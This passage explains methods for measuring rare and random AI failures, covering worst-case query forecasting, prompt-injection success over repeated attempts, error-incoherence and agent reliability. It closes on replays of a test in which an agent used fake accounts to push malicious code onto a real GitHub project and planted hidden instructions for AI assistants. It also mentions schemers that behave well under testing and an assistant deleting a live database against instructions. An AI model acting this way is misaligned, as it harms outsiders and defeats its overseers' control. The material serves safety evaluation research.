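Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each topic, a language model wrote 100,000 queries that sought harmful information. In most of the experiments, the researchers calculated the probability that the model being tested would write one fixed harmful sentence, rather than sampling answers. This calculation takes a single pass through the model and can yield probabilities far too small to find by sampling, but it ignores every other way of giving the same information.

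Of the forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes tested, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside that range must have been far off. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

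In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 to 500 real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would exceed 50%. They also forecast how often a model would pick a misaligned option, such as one that increased its own power, in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. When no query in the test had passed 50%, which is when a forecast matters most, the errors were closer, at 14 points for the forecasts and 18 for the simpler method.

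The test and deployment queries for each topic came from the same source, so the results show only how well the method works on more queries of the same kind. Real attackers change their queries in response to the model's answers. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the paper, describes forecasting for millions of queries, but the largest real comparison involved 500,000, drawn with repetition from a set of 100,000.

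The straight line also assumes that the worst queries are extreme versions of the ones in the test. If a model has a hidden trigger and no test query contains it, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary failures, so the line cannot predict failures caused by the trigger. Similarly, a test of 50 prompts from Set B has about a 60% chance of including none of the ten bad ones, in which case all 50 would have an elicitation probability of zero.

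Jones and colleagues suggest that a developer could also apply the method after release. The highest elicitation probability among recent queries would show how close a model is to producing some harmful behavior, and forecasts based on real traffic would be less vulnerable to changes in the kinds of queries people send.

### Success by number of attempts

Attackers can often retry easily, so several organizations now measure how the chance of success grows with repeated attempts. Much of this work concerns agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in an email, file or website to make an AI agent that reads them do something harmful.

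In January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which reports hijacking attacks on an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Attacks aimed at five harmful tasks succeeded 57% of the time on a single attempt. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%.

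If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, practically all of them would have succeeded at least once in 25 attempts. The 20% that never did must have had a very low chance, or none. The results look like a mixture of the two patterns, with some attacks working or failing consistently and others needing several tries.

Changing the attack raised the success rate more than repeating it did. In a separate test, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new attack that testers developed for this model succeeded 81% of the time. This test used different tasks from the test of repeated attacks, so the sizes of the increases aren't strictly comparable.

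*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a much larger set of attacks from a public competition, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in most scenarios, also gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants had not run out of attacks that worked.

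A low overall success rate for attacks can hide scenarios where the model is more vulnerable. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, and all the successful ones were in 13 of the 37 scenarios. If the same number of successes had been spread at random over scenarios that were attacked equally often, about seven scenarios would have had none, instead of 24. Participants chose which scenarios to attack, so some of the clustering may reflect where they put their effort.

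Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others. Those that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also concludes that attacks tend to transfer from robust models to weaker ones but not the reverse. A tester with a limited budget can therefore start with attacks that have already beaten a strong model.

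The attacks didn't always work again on the model they had originally broken, though at least half did for the Claude and GPT models. Some of the rest had probably succeeded by chance, since participants could try an attack several times and submit the attempt that worked. A developer who checks a repair by running each previously successful attack once would therefore count some as fixed even if the repair had done nothing.

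Some developers now include the number of attempts in their reports. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's testing, breaks down success rates for hijacking by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. VentureBeat reported that attacks on an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. With safeguards on, attacks succeeded 57.1% of the time within 200 attempts. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. If that means 200 attempts in all, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% under the 3/n rule.

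Later models have improved. One example is in Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. In September, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

Training can lower the success rate of attacks, however many attempts are made. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), attackers had up to 7,200 tries at each harmful request, with small random changes to the text each time. On Llama 2 7B, the paper's training method cut the share of requests that eventually succeeded from 98% to 14%, while two other methods cut it to 22% and 58%. On Gemma 2 2B, the paper's method cut the share from 82% to 12%, and a rival method cut it to 8%. Because the text changed with every try, these figures combine the effects of repeating a prompt and rewording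 it.

### Dividing a test between breadth and depth

With a fixed number of samples, a tester can try many prompts a few times each (breadth) or a few prompts many times (depth). For estimating the average failure rate, breadth is at least as good. If the tester picks m prompts at random and draws k samples from each, the variance of the estimate is

(V_b + V_w/k) / m

where V_b is the variance of the error rates between prompts, and V_w is the average variance between samples from the same prompt. Set A has only the variance within prompts, and set B has only the variance between them.

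The table compares two ways of using 10,000 samples, assuming an unlimited supply of prompts like those in each set. The figures are standard errors, in percentage points, around the true rate of 1%.

| Test | Prompts like set A | Prompts like set B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 prompts, one sample each | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 prompts, 100 samples each | 0.1 | 1.0 |

For prompts like those in set B, the deep test is ten times less precise, and there is a 37% chance that none of its 100 prompts fail.

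New prompts aren't free, though. Somebody has to write them and check that they are realistic, while more samples from an existing prompt cost only computing and grading. If each prompt costs c and each sample costs s, the most precise estimate for a given budget comes from drawing

k = √(c·V_w / (s·V_b))

samples per prompt. If a prompt costs $5, a sample costs 5 cents and the two variances are equal, the best number is ten. The tester can estimate both variances from a small trial.

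Testers need to sample each prompt many times when someone might retry. The average rate of harmful outputs is 1% in both of the original sets, but an attacker who can send any prompt 100 times will get a harmful output from about 63% of the prompts in set A and 1% of those in set B. Testers should therefore draw about as many samples per prompt as an attacker could, at least for prompts where a single harmful answer would do serious damage.

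A sensible plan is to first draw one or a few samples from each of as many prompts as the budget allows, at the temperature the product will use. The tester then reruns each failed prompt about 20 times to see whether its error is reproducible or random. Some of the budget should go to drawing many samples from prompts that passed, because in set A these are just as risky as those that failed. If the tester picks 50 such prompts at random and draws 100 samples from each, about 32 will fail at least once in set A and none will in set B.

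When a language model writes the test prompts, the tester also has to choose between a cheap model that writes many and an expensive one that writes fewer, better ones. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose between Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 223 settings. They tested 100 to 1,000 queries from each model, extrapolated to the number the full budget would buy, and picked the model with the higher forecast for its worst query. The forecasts picked the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that was better in more settings. When the two models' worst queries differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. In one case, Sonnet's queries were better and improved faster as their number grew, but ten times as many queries from Haiku still found a worse failure.

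## Random and systematic failure in long reasoning and agent tasks

Most of the prompts discussed so far call for one short answer. An AI agent that repairs software may write thousands of tokens and take dozens of actions, and two runs can diverge at any token or action. If each of 100 steps independently has a 1% chance of going wrong and a single mistake ruins the task, the agent succeeds in about 37% of runs. An agent can also fail a long task the same way in every run, for example because it misreads the instructions or pursues a goal that nobody intended.

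In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked which kind of failure will dominate as models become more capable and their tasks get longer. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns a system that steadily and competently pursues the wrong goal. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, had earlier suggested that more intelligent systems may instead behave like a "hot mess", with actions that serve no consistent goal. His evidence was an informal survey in which five people ranked 60 AI models, organisms, humans and institutions by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

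### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Statisticians divide the error of a set of predictions into bias, which is the error of the average prediction, and variance, which is the scatter of the individual predictions around that average. Traditionally, the predictions come from training a model several times. Hägele and colleagues instead compared one trained model's repeated answers to the same question.

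For a multiple-choice question, write each answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for every other option. If y is the list for the right answer, f is the list for one sample and f̂ is the average of the lists over all samples, then

E‖y − f‖² = ‖y − f̂‖² + E‖f̂ − f‖²

where E means the average over samples and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The left side is the error, and the two terms on the right are the squared bias and the variance.

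Suppose a model chooses the right option, A, in 50% of samples and B and C in 25% each. The squared bias is 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25², or 0.375. A right answer has an error of 0 and a wrong one has an error of 2 (1² for the option the model should have chosen and 1² for the one it chose), so the average error is 1. Subtracting the squared bias leaves a variance of 0.625.

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

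error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

with both sums taken over all the questions in a set.

| Share of samples choosing A (right), B and C | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 0%, 100%, 0% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 90%, 10%, 0% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| 10%, 90%, 0% | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.1 |

A model that always chooses the same wrong option scores 0. A score near 1 means the average answer is almost right and nearly all the error comes from variation between answers.

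For multiple-choice questions, the paper's main results use another measure of error, cross-entropy, which penalizes a model for giving the right option a low probability. Here f(c) is the probability that one sample gives to option c, and the error splits as

−E[Σ y(c) ln f(c)] = D(y‖f̄) + E[D(f̄‖f)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p(c) ln(p(c)/q(c)), a measure of how much the distribution q differs from p. The first term on the right is the bias and the second is the variance. The average f̄ is a geometric mean, proportional to exp(E[ln f(c)]). (The paper prints the equation without the minus sign, which would make the error negative.)

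### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested three of the leading reasoning models of mid-2025 (Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini) and open Qwen3 models of several sizes. They drew at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included GPQA, the general-knowledge test MMLU, and safety questions, such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals. For each GPQA and MMLU question, they used ten different sets of example questions and sampled three answers with each set, so the variance on these tests includes some effects of wording as well as chance.

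They also used SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs real software and unit tests check the result. Each test counts as a separate pass-or-fail question. If a test passes in a share q of runs, its error is 1 − q, its squared bias is (1 − q)² and its variance is q(1 − q), so its error-incoherence is q.

The most consistent finding was that error-incoherence rises with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. For Qwen3, the trend looked nearly the same at every model size. Some of the safety questions had no answer options, so bias was not defined for them. For these, the researchers converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measured only the scatter, which also generally rose with length. In one extreme example, which they chose for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between two options in almost every sample when they asked about disconnecting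 it.

Model size had mixed effects on error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their error-incoherence was lower on the easy questions, but on the hardest it held steady or rose with size, though the results were noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest questions, but Llama 3 models did not.

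In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers take this as a sign that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. However, the models ran at temperature zero, so the variance came from their different starting points. A rerun from the same starting point should have repeated its error, so the experiment is weak evidence about stochastic errors.

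Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. To test this, they drew 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of E answers, with E as high as 32. The variance fell in proportion to 1/E and the bias stayed the same, as theory predicts. For the model that splits 50–25–25, the same rule gives these figures:

| Answers averaged | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
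|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1.000 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 0.375 | 0.025 | 0.400 | 0.06 |

Averaging more answers never brings the error below 0.375, but a majority vote over 25 samples would usually return the right answer, A, because it is the most common.

### The dispute over what the ratio shows

The paper drew a lot of criticism, partly because its early version stressed that larger models are often more incoherent. Critics pointed out that error-incoherence fell or stayed the same in most comparisons as models got larger. For Gemma 3 on MMLU, it fell in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the fifth. One author replied that the survey and the optimizer experiment showed a clear rise, but agreed that the relationship is complex.

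Hägele and colleagues also conceded that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion. Readers took it to mean that a model makes many errors or contradicts itself within one answer, but the paper measures only how much a model's errors differ between samples. They accepted that some of their writing, especially in the blog post, had overstated what the results imply about superintelligent systems. They stand by the finding about length, but their revised post uses the term "error incoherence" and describes its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent.

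A ratio doesn't measure how much harm a model does. In the earlier example of two sets of 1,000 prompts, every prompt in set A gets a harmful answer 1% of the time, while ten prompts in set B always get one. If each answer is scored as a pass or a fail, set A has an error-incoherence of 0.99 and set B has 0, yet both produce about ten harmful answers per thousand samples. An author replied that random failures are still the better kind to have, because a model whose bad behavior varies between copies and over time is less likely to carry out a harmful plan. That seems right for a plan that takes many coordinated steps, but the variation doesn't help when a single action, such as deleting a database, does the damage.

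Others objected that the finding about length was trivial, because harder questions both take longer and cause more careless mistakes. Hägele and colleagues address this in the paper by splitting each question's samples at the median length and comparing the halves. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence on both GPQA and SWE-bench, although accuracy was about the same in both halves, so differences in difficulty between questions can't be the whole explanation.

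But this comparison doesn't show that long reasoning *causes* the scatter. A short argument may justify only one or two of the options in a question, while a long one can make a plausible case for any of them. That would be a property of the question, so it would appear whichever model answered it. A model might also reason longer in runs where it is already wavering. One of the paper's results points away from a simple causal explanation. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They say they did not investigate the mechanism.

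The most important objection for safety concerns a schemer, a model that behaves well under testing while pursuing a hidden goal. One author argued that a schemer fits the framework easily because it would consistently cause an outcome nobody wanted, which is bias. This is true only if the test measures that outcome. Suppose a schemer answers ordinary exam questions as well as it can and gets each one right 95% of the time. Its few mistakes are random, so it looks incoherent and harmless. Its bias would appear only in a test that recreated the situation in which it acts on its hidden goal and counted that action as an error.

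Variation isn't always an error. A good rock-paper-scissors player has to be unpredictable, and a writer who asks for story ideas wants different ones each time. Hägele and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing tasks with a definite right answer, but this limits what their results can show about open-ended goals.

They also offer a theoretical reason to expect random errors: very few of the possible systems that evolve step by step behave like optimizers of a fixed goal. Critics answered that very few of them write grammatical English either, yet training produces models that do. One author agreed and said the point was that every such property takes work to instill. Developers are doing that work because customers want agents that can stay on task for days. In the author's view, this reduces the total error but does not particularly push the remaining error toward either bias or variance.

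The paper's main caveat is about badly chosen training goals. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into a part where the model departs from its training objective and a part where that objective departs from what people wanted. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks. If it isn't, they worry that it would come to make up most of the error, because more capable models may eliminate the variance and the first kind of bias. For example, suppose a company rewards a support agent for closing requests quickly, and the agent learns to close them unsolved. The agent makes no error by the training objective, but its error relative to what the company wanted is pure bias, and a more capable agent would repeat it more reliably.

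### How higher accuracy raises the score

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a more basic problem with the comparisons between model sizes. Most of them record each sample as a single letter. To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, the KL calculation gives the other letters a probability of about one in a trillion, and the geometric mean then puts nearly all its weight on the most common answer. So if the most common answer is right, the bias is almost zero and the formula counts the whole error as variance, however rare the wrong answers are.

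They scored invented sets of nine votes with the published code. The last column shows the squared-error version for comparison, calculated with the formula above.

| Votes for A (right), B and C | Error-incoherence, KL | Error-incoherence, squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 0 | 1.000 | 0.89 |
| 1, 8, 0 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| 4, 3, 2 | 0.997 | 0.58 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 0.940 | 0.50 |

The model that is right eight times out of nine gets the maximum KL score, higher than a model that picks at random. The squared-error version is less extreme, but it still scores the accurate model high and the inaccurate model low, even though their answers vary equally. When a model chooses between two answers, its squared-error score equals its accuracy.

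Over a whole test, the KL score is roughly the number of samples that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the number that differ from the right answer. A question that a model gets wrong in every sample adds only to the denominator, so the score rises when a larger model gets that question right, even if its other answers stay the same. Graham and colleagues therefore reanalyzed the paper's data with four other measures: the entropy of the answers, how often two samples disagree, how often a sample differs from the most common answer, and how often a model misses a question that it usually gets right. On both the hardest fifth of MMLU and GPQA, all four fell from the smallest to the largest model in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families.

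This undermines the claim that larger models behave less consistently on hard questions, but probably not the finding about length. Models are less accurate on the questions they reason about longest, which should lower the score, yet the score rose.

Mistakes in the answer key could distort the results for easy questions in the opposite direction. Hägele and colleagues assume the key has no mistakes. If the key is wrong and a model gives the correct answer every time, the calculation counts this as pure bias. As models improve on easy questions, such cases make up more of their remaining "errors", which could explain part of the fall in error-incoherence.

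Graham and colleagues also argue that a coherent model can vary its answers because a question is ambiguous or because it has no preference between the options. They wrote 175 questions meant to exclude both causes, asked each one 20 times, and had Claude Opus 4.8 group the answers into positions that one speaker could not sincerely hold together. Across 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models, the entropy over these groups averaged only 0.06 nats, and each model held a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions.

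The exceptions were models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. When Graham and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 who it was 20 times, it took the same position every time. A version trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible accounts of itself and averaged 0.89 nats over all the questions. Researchers use such models as stand-ins for AI systems with bad goals, so this is awkward, because a model that describes itself in five ways can't show much about how a system with one steady bad goal would behave. (The insecure-code model had also become worse at school mathematics, so some of the scatter may be general damage from the training.)

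### Why short factual questions show a different trend

Tan and colleagues found that, on short factual questions, repeated errors made up a larger share of errors in larger models because inconsistent errors became much rarer. Hägele and colleagues found the same trend on easy questions but not on hard ones.

An invented example shows how both patterns can arise. Each test has 100 questions. The model always gets some wrong, gets some right in half of its samples, and always gets the rest right. Scoring each answer as right or wrong, as with the unit tests, gives:

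| Test and model | Always wrong | Right half the time | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, small model | 5 | 20 | 0.33 |
| Easy, large model | 5 | 4 | 0.14 |
| Hard, small model | 60 | 20 | 0.07 |
| Hard, large model | 20 | 20 | 0.17 |

On the easy test, the large model avoids most of the small model's varying errors but still makes the five repeated ones, as in Tan and colleagues' data. On the hard test, it correctly answers 40 questions that the small model always got wrong. Its score is more than double the small model's, although its answers vary on the same number of questions.

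Another difference that could matter is that Tan and colleagues' models wrote short answers without a separate reasoning mode, while the Qwen3 models reasoned at length and then chose from a list. But the reanalysis by Graham and colleagues removes much of the apparent conflict, since it suggests that larger models' answers vary less than smaller models' on hard questions too. The two studies' results differ mainly in which errors remain, and that depends on how many questions the larger model still can't answer.

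### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Developers usually report an agent's average success rate, which combines reproducible and random failures. Two other figures help to separate them. Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent completes in at least one of k runs, and pass^k is the share that it completes in all k. If an agent completes a task with probability p in each run, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and its chance of succeeding every time is pᵏ.

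| Agent with 60% average success | At least one success in five runs | Five successes in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Always completes the same 60% of tasks | 60% | 60% |
| Completes every task 60% of the time | 99% | 8% |

The owner of the first agent can find out which tasks it fails and avoid assigning it those tasks, but the second agent might fail any task on any day.

To measure how much agents vary in practice, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, a set of research tasks that involve web browsing and files, and τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so they kept only the remaining 26. For each task, they computed an outcome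 consistency of

(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaged it over the tasks. The score is 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail and 0 if they split evenly. With five runs, a 4–1 split scores 0.36 and a 3–2 split scores 0.04.

An early version of the formula mistakenly gave a score of 0 to every task without a unanimous result, so the first published figures, which went down to 30%, were too low. But using only a few runs inflates an agent's score, because runs can agree by luck. An agent that succeeds at random half the time would average 0.2 over five runs, not 0.

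In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which gives the corrected results averaged over both benchmarks, consistency is only weakly related to accuracy. The least accurate agent completed 16.7% of tasks and had an outcome consistency of 0.80, while the most accurate completed 80.0% and scored 0.85. The least consistent agent scored 0.55 and had an accuracy of 50.3%.

Part of this pattern arises because accuracy limits how much an agent's results can vary. An agent with accuracy a can have an average variance of at most a(1 − a), which is highest at 50% accuracy and near zero for an agent that fails nearly everything. The least accurate agent shows about 36% of the variance that its accuracy allows, and the most accurate shows about 23%. Consistency has therefore improved in a way that is not visible in the raw scores, but the improvement is modest for such a large gain in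 accuracy.

Results for single models can be used to calculate how often each model succeeded once or every time. The accuracy and consistency figures in the table come from Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The paper describes five runs per task, but these figures exactly fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks, so the other columns assume three runs.

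| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Tasks with mixed results | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Tasks with at least one success | 8 to 10 | 18 or 19 | 23 or 24 |
| Tasks with three successes | 1 to 3 | 12 or 13 | 18 or 19 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.21 |

Accuracy nearly quadrupled between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, but the number of tasks with mixed results fell only from seven to five. Error-incoherence rose even so, because the tasks that the agent *always* failed fell much faster. This is the effect that Graham and colleagues describe, in real data. (Three runs are too few for a precise estimate of the variance, and they tend to make it look too small.)

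Most of the variation in the study arose without deliberate randomness. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, though reasoning models ran at their default settings. The small arithmetic differences described earlier can therefore change the result of an agent's task, since one different token near the start can lead to a different search, web page and plan. Rabanser and colleagues warn that agents running at higher temperatures may be less reliable than the study's results suggest.

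The agents tended to choose the same kinds of actions from run to run but in a different order. Their token and compute use also varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which the researchers attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task. Some of the smaller models' consistency may again come from repeatedly failing the same tasks.

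Newer models are more consistent on τ-bench, but their combined reliability score has improved little on GAIA. This score covers consistency, but also how well agents cope with disruptions and predict their own failures. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. τ-bench's airline tasks allow only a limited set of actions, which may make consistency easier. These results come from only two benchmarks, each run with one software setup, so it is hard to know how far they generalize.

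In *New Paper*, an article about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give three reasons their concern might prove wrong. The choice of measures is partly subjective. Reliability would also stop mattering as a separate question if accuracy became high enough, which they put at 99.9% to 99.999% for unsupervised, high-stakes work. Finally, reliability may be improving quickly, even if more slowly than accuracy. If the current trend continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years. The researchers doubt it will, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

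### Why an agent often can't average its actions

If much of an agent's error is variance, averaging several runs should remove that part of the error. This is easy for a question with a written answer, because the extra answers change nothing outside the computer. But an agent's actions can change the situation for later runs. Suppose an airline's agent would approve a refund in three runs out of five and refuse it in the other two. If the first run pays the customer, the second run has to decide on a refund the customer has already received. There is also no sensible way to average sending an email with not sending it.

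Hägele and colleagues note that their averaging experiment requires several attempts from one starting point, and the world usually can't be reset. They expect other kinds of error correction to reduce variance too, but an agent has to apply them before an error becomes permanent. According to Rabanser and colleagues, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database in 2025 despite instructions that forbade it. Even if the assistant would have left the database alone in nine other runs, those runs would not have restored the data.

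One way around the problem is to vote on proposed actions instead of results. The agent drafts its next action five times, a program picks the most common draft, and the agent carries out only that one. A 50-step task then requires 250 drafts. The program also needs a way to decide when two drafts amount to the same action. Voting doesn't help if most of the drafts propose the wrong action.

Software is an easier case because an agent can work on a copy. This is why Hägele and colleagues could run each SWE-bench task 30 times. A developer can do the same, run the unit tests on every result and accept only one that passes, so a bad attempt wastes only computing time. Backups allow similar retries on some live systems, though they can't undo an email that a customer has already read. An agent's state also includes its plans and what it has inferred so far, and Rabanser and colleagues list how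 to save and restore that state reliably as an open research question.

A person can approve permanent actions before an agent takes them. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants became popular despite their errors because people review the output, and that an agent with a 90% success rate may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own. Which test result is relevant therefore depends on whether someone can discard a bad attempt. If someone can, it is the share of tasks with at least one success, which for GPT-5.5 is 23 or 24 of the 26 airline tasks. If the first attempt always counts, the safer guide is the share of tasks with no failures, which is 18 or 19 of the 26.

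## Replaying a safety incident to see whether it recurs

A harmful action by an AI agent may be a fluke or what the model usually does in that situation. Overseers can find out which by restoring the situation and letting the model continue from it many times, with simulated tools so that nobody gets hurt. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this in 2026 after an incident in one of its tests.

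### The incident of July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* describes tests in late July of how well models could break into simulated computer networks. AISI did 122 runs across seven models, deliberately giving the models internet access and leaving the developers' cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous activity) off.

In the worst run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and chose a project unrelated to the test. It submitted a malicious change to the project, used fake accounts to press the real maintainer to accept it, and planted hidden instructions for AI coding assistants. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm. At one point its reasoning included the words "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine", according to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also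 Lost Control*, but the model continued the attack.

AISI accepts some of the blame because, in several runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where the instructions were correct.

### Counting runs and actions

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs (about 8%), but that average isn't representative of any of the seven models.

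| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs (95% interval) | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% (11% to 35%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% (0.5% to 15%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% (0% to 8%) | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% (4.5% to 14.4%) | 19 |

The nine runs for Mythos 5 come from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and the figures for the five other models follow by subtraction. If every run had been equally likely to go wrong, Mythos 5 would have had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of accounting for at least nine of the ten.

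The number of actions measures how far a run went, so dividing the 19 actions by 122, which gives 16%, would not show how often runs go wrong. An agent that sets out to deceive a maintainer will open accounts, write messages and edit its earlier posts as parts of one plan. Most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity by one agent. Willison (2026) describes a timeline of the worst run, which covers 34.5 hours.

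Even the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The tasks also differed, since only some runs had the faulty instructions. The intervals in the table are therefore probably too narrow.

The model's actions also varied across the nine Mythos 5 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's review of the other eight. In six, the model repeatedly guessed at the password of the computer used for the test, and in five it tried to plant instructions for AI code reviewers. Whether the incident "recurred" therefore depends on what counts as a recurrence. The model took unsanctioned actions of some kind in all nine runs, but apparently pressed a maintainer through fake accounts in only one. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities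 in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called that conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

### Restarting from a saved point

Rerunning the whole test is a slow way to study the worst run. If one run in 43 goes that far, there is a 79% chance that none of ten new runs will. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) instead restarted the worst run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious change.

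Long tasks produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the software periodically has the model summarize its work and continue from the summary. Such a summary can serve as a saved state. The AISI researchers

1. generated a summary at the chosen point,
2. edited what it said about the maintainer and the test,
3. let a model continue for up to 50 turns while a simulator without internet access made up the results of its commands, using the original records where it could, and
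4. had Claude Opus 5 judge whether the model had continued the attack, counting preparations as well as attempts.

The original summary misleadingly called the real people "personas", so the researchers replaced such words with neutral ones in every version. They then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that nothing in the test network used the project, that the maintainer was outside the authorized targets, and that the attack would affect real people. They tested nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16 in steps of two, and drew 25 samples at each, or 225 per model.

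The clarifications did not lower Mythos 5's attack rate. With all 16 in place, it continued the attack in 25 of 25 samples, which puts the true rate between 87% and 100%. The attack was therefore a reproducible error from the saved state, although most runs from the start of the task contained no unsanctioned action.

For a fresh run, the chance of this attack by this route is

P(attack) = P(reaching the saved state) × P(attack from the saved state)

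The replay measures only how often the model continues the attack once it has reached the replayed state. If 2% of runs reach that state and all of them continue, the model attacks in 2% of runs. An overseer who reported the 100% replay rate as the overall attack rate would overstate it by a factor of 50.

The saved state also includes a plan. By that point Mythos 5 had opened an account and posted a message containing hidden instructions, and the summary listed the malicious change among the next steps. A different model that starts from this summary therefore starts partway through the attack, with the next steps already planned. Across ten models, 42% of the replays continued the attack, so the situation itself seems to account for part of the behavior. However, Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, so the situation doesn't make an attack inevitable.

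XenoSpectrum reports that, in the October assessments, recognizing harm early made attacks less frequent, but attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. A replay that starts mid-attack will therefore tend to give a higher attack rate than one that starts before the model has picked a target. Replaying from several saved states along the run would show where the outcome becomes fixed.

### Facts and prohibitions

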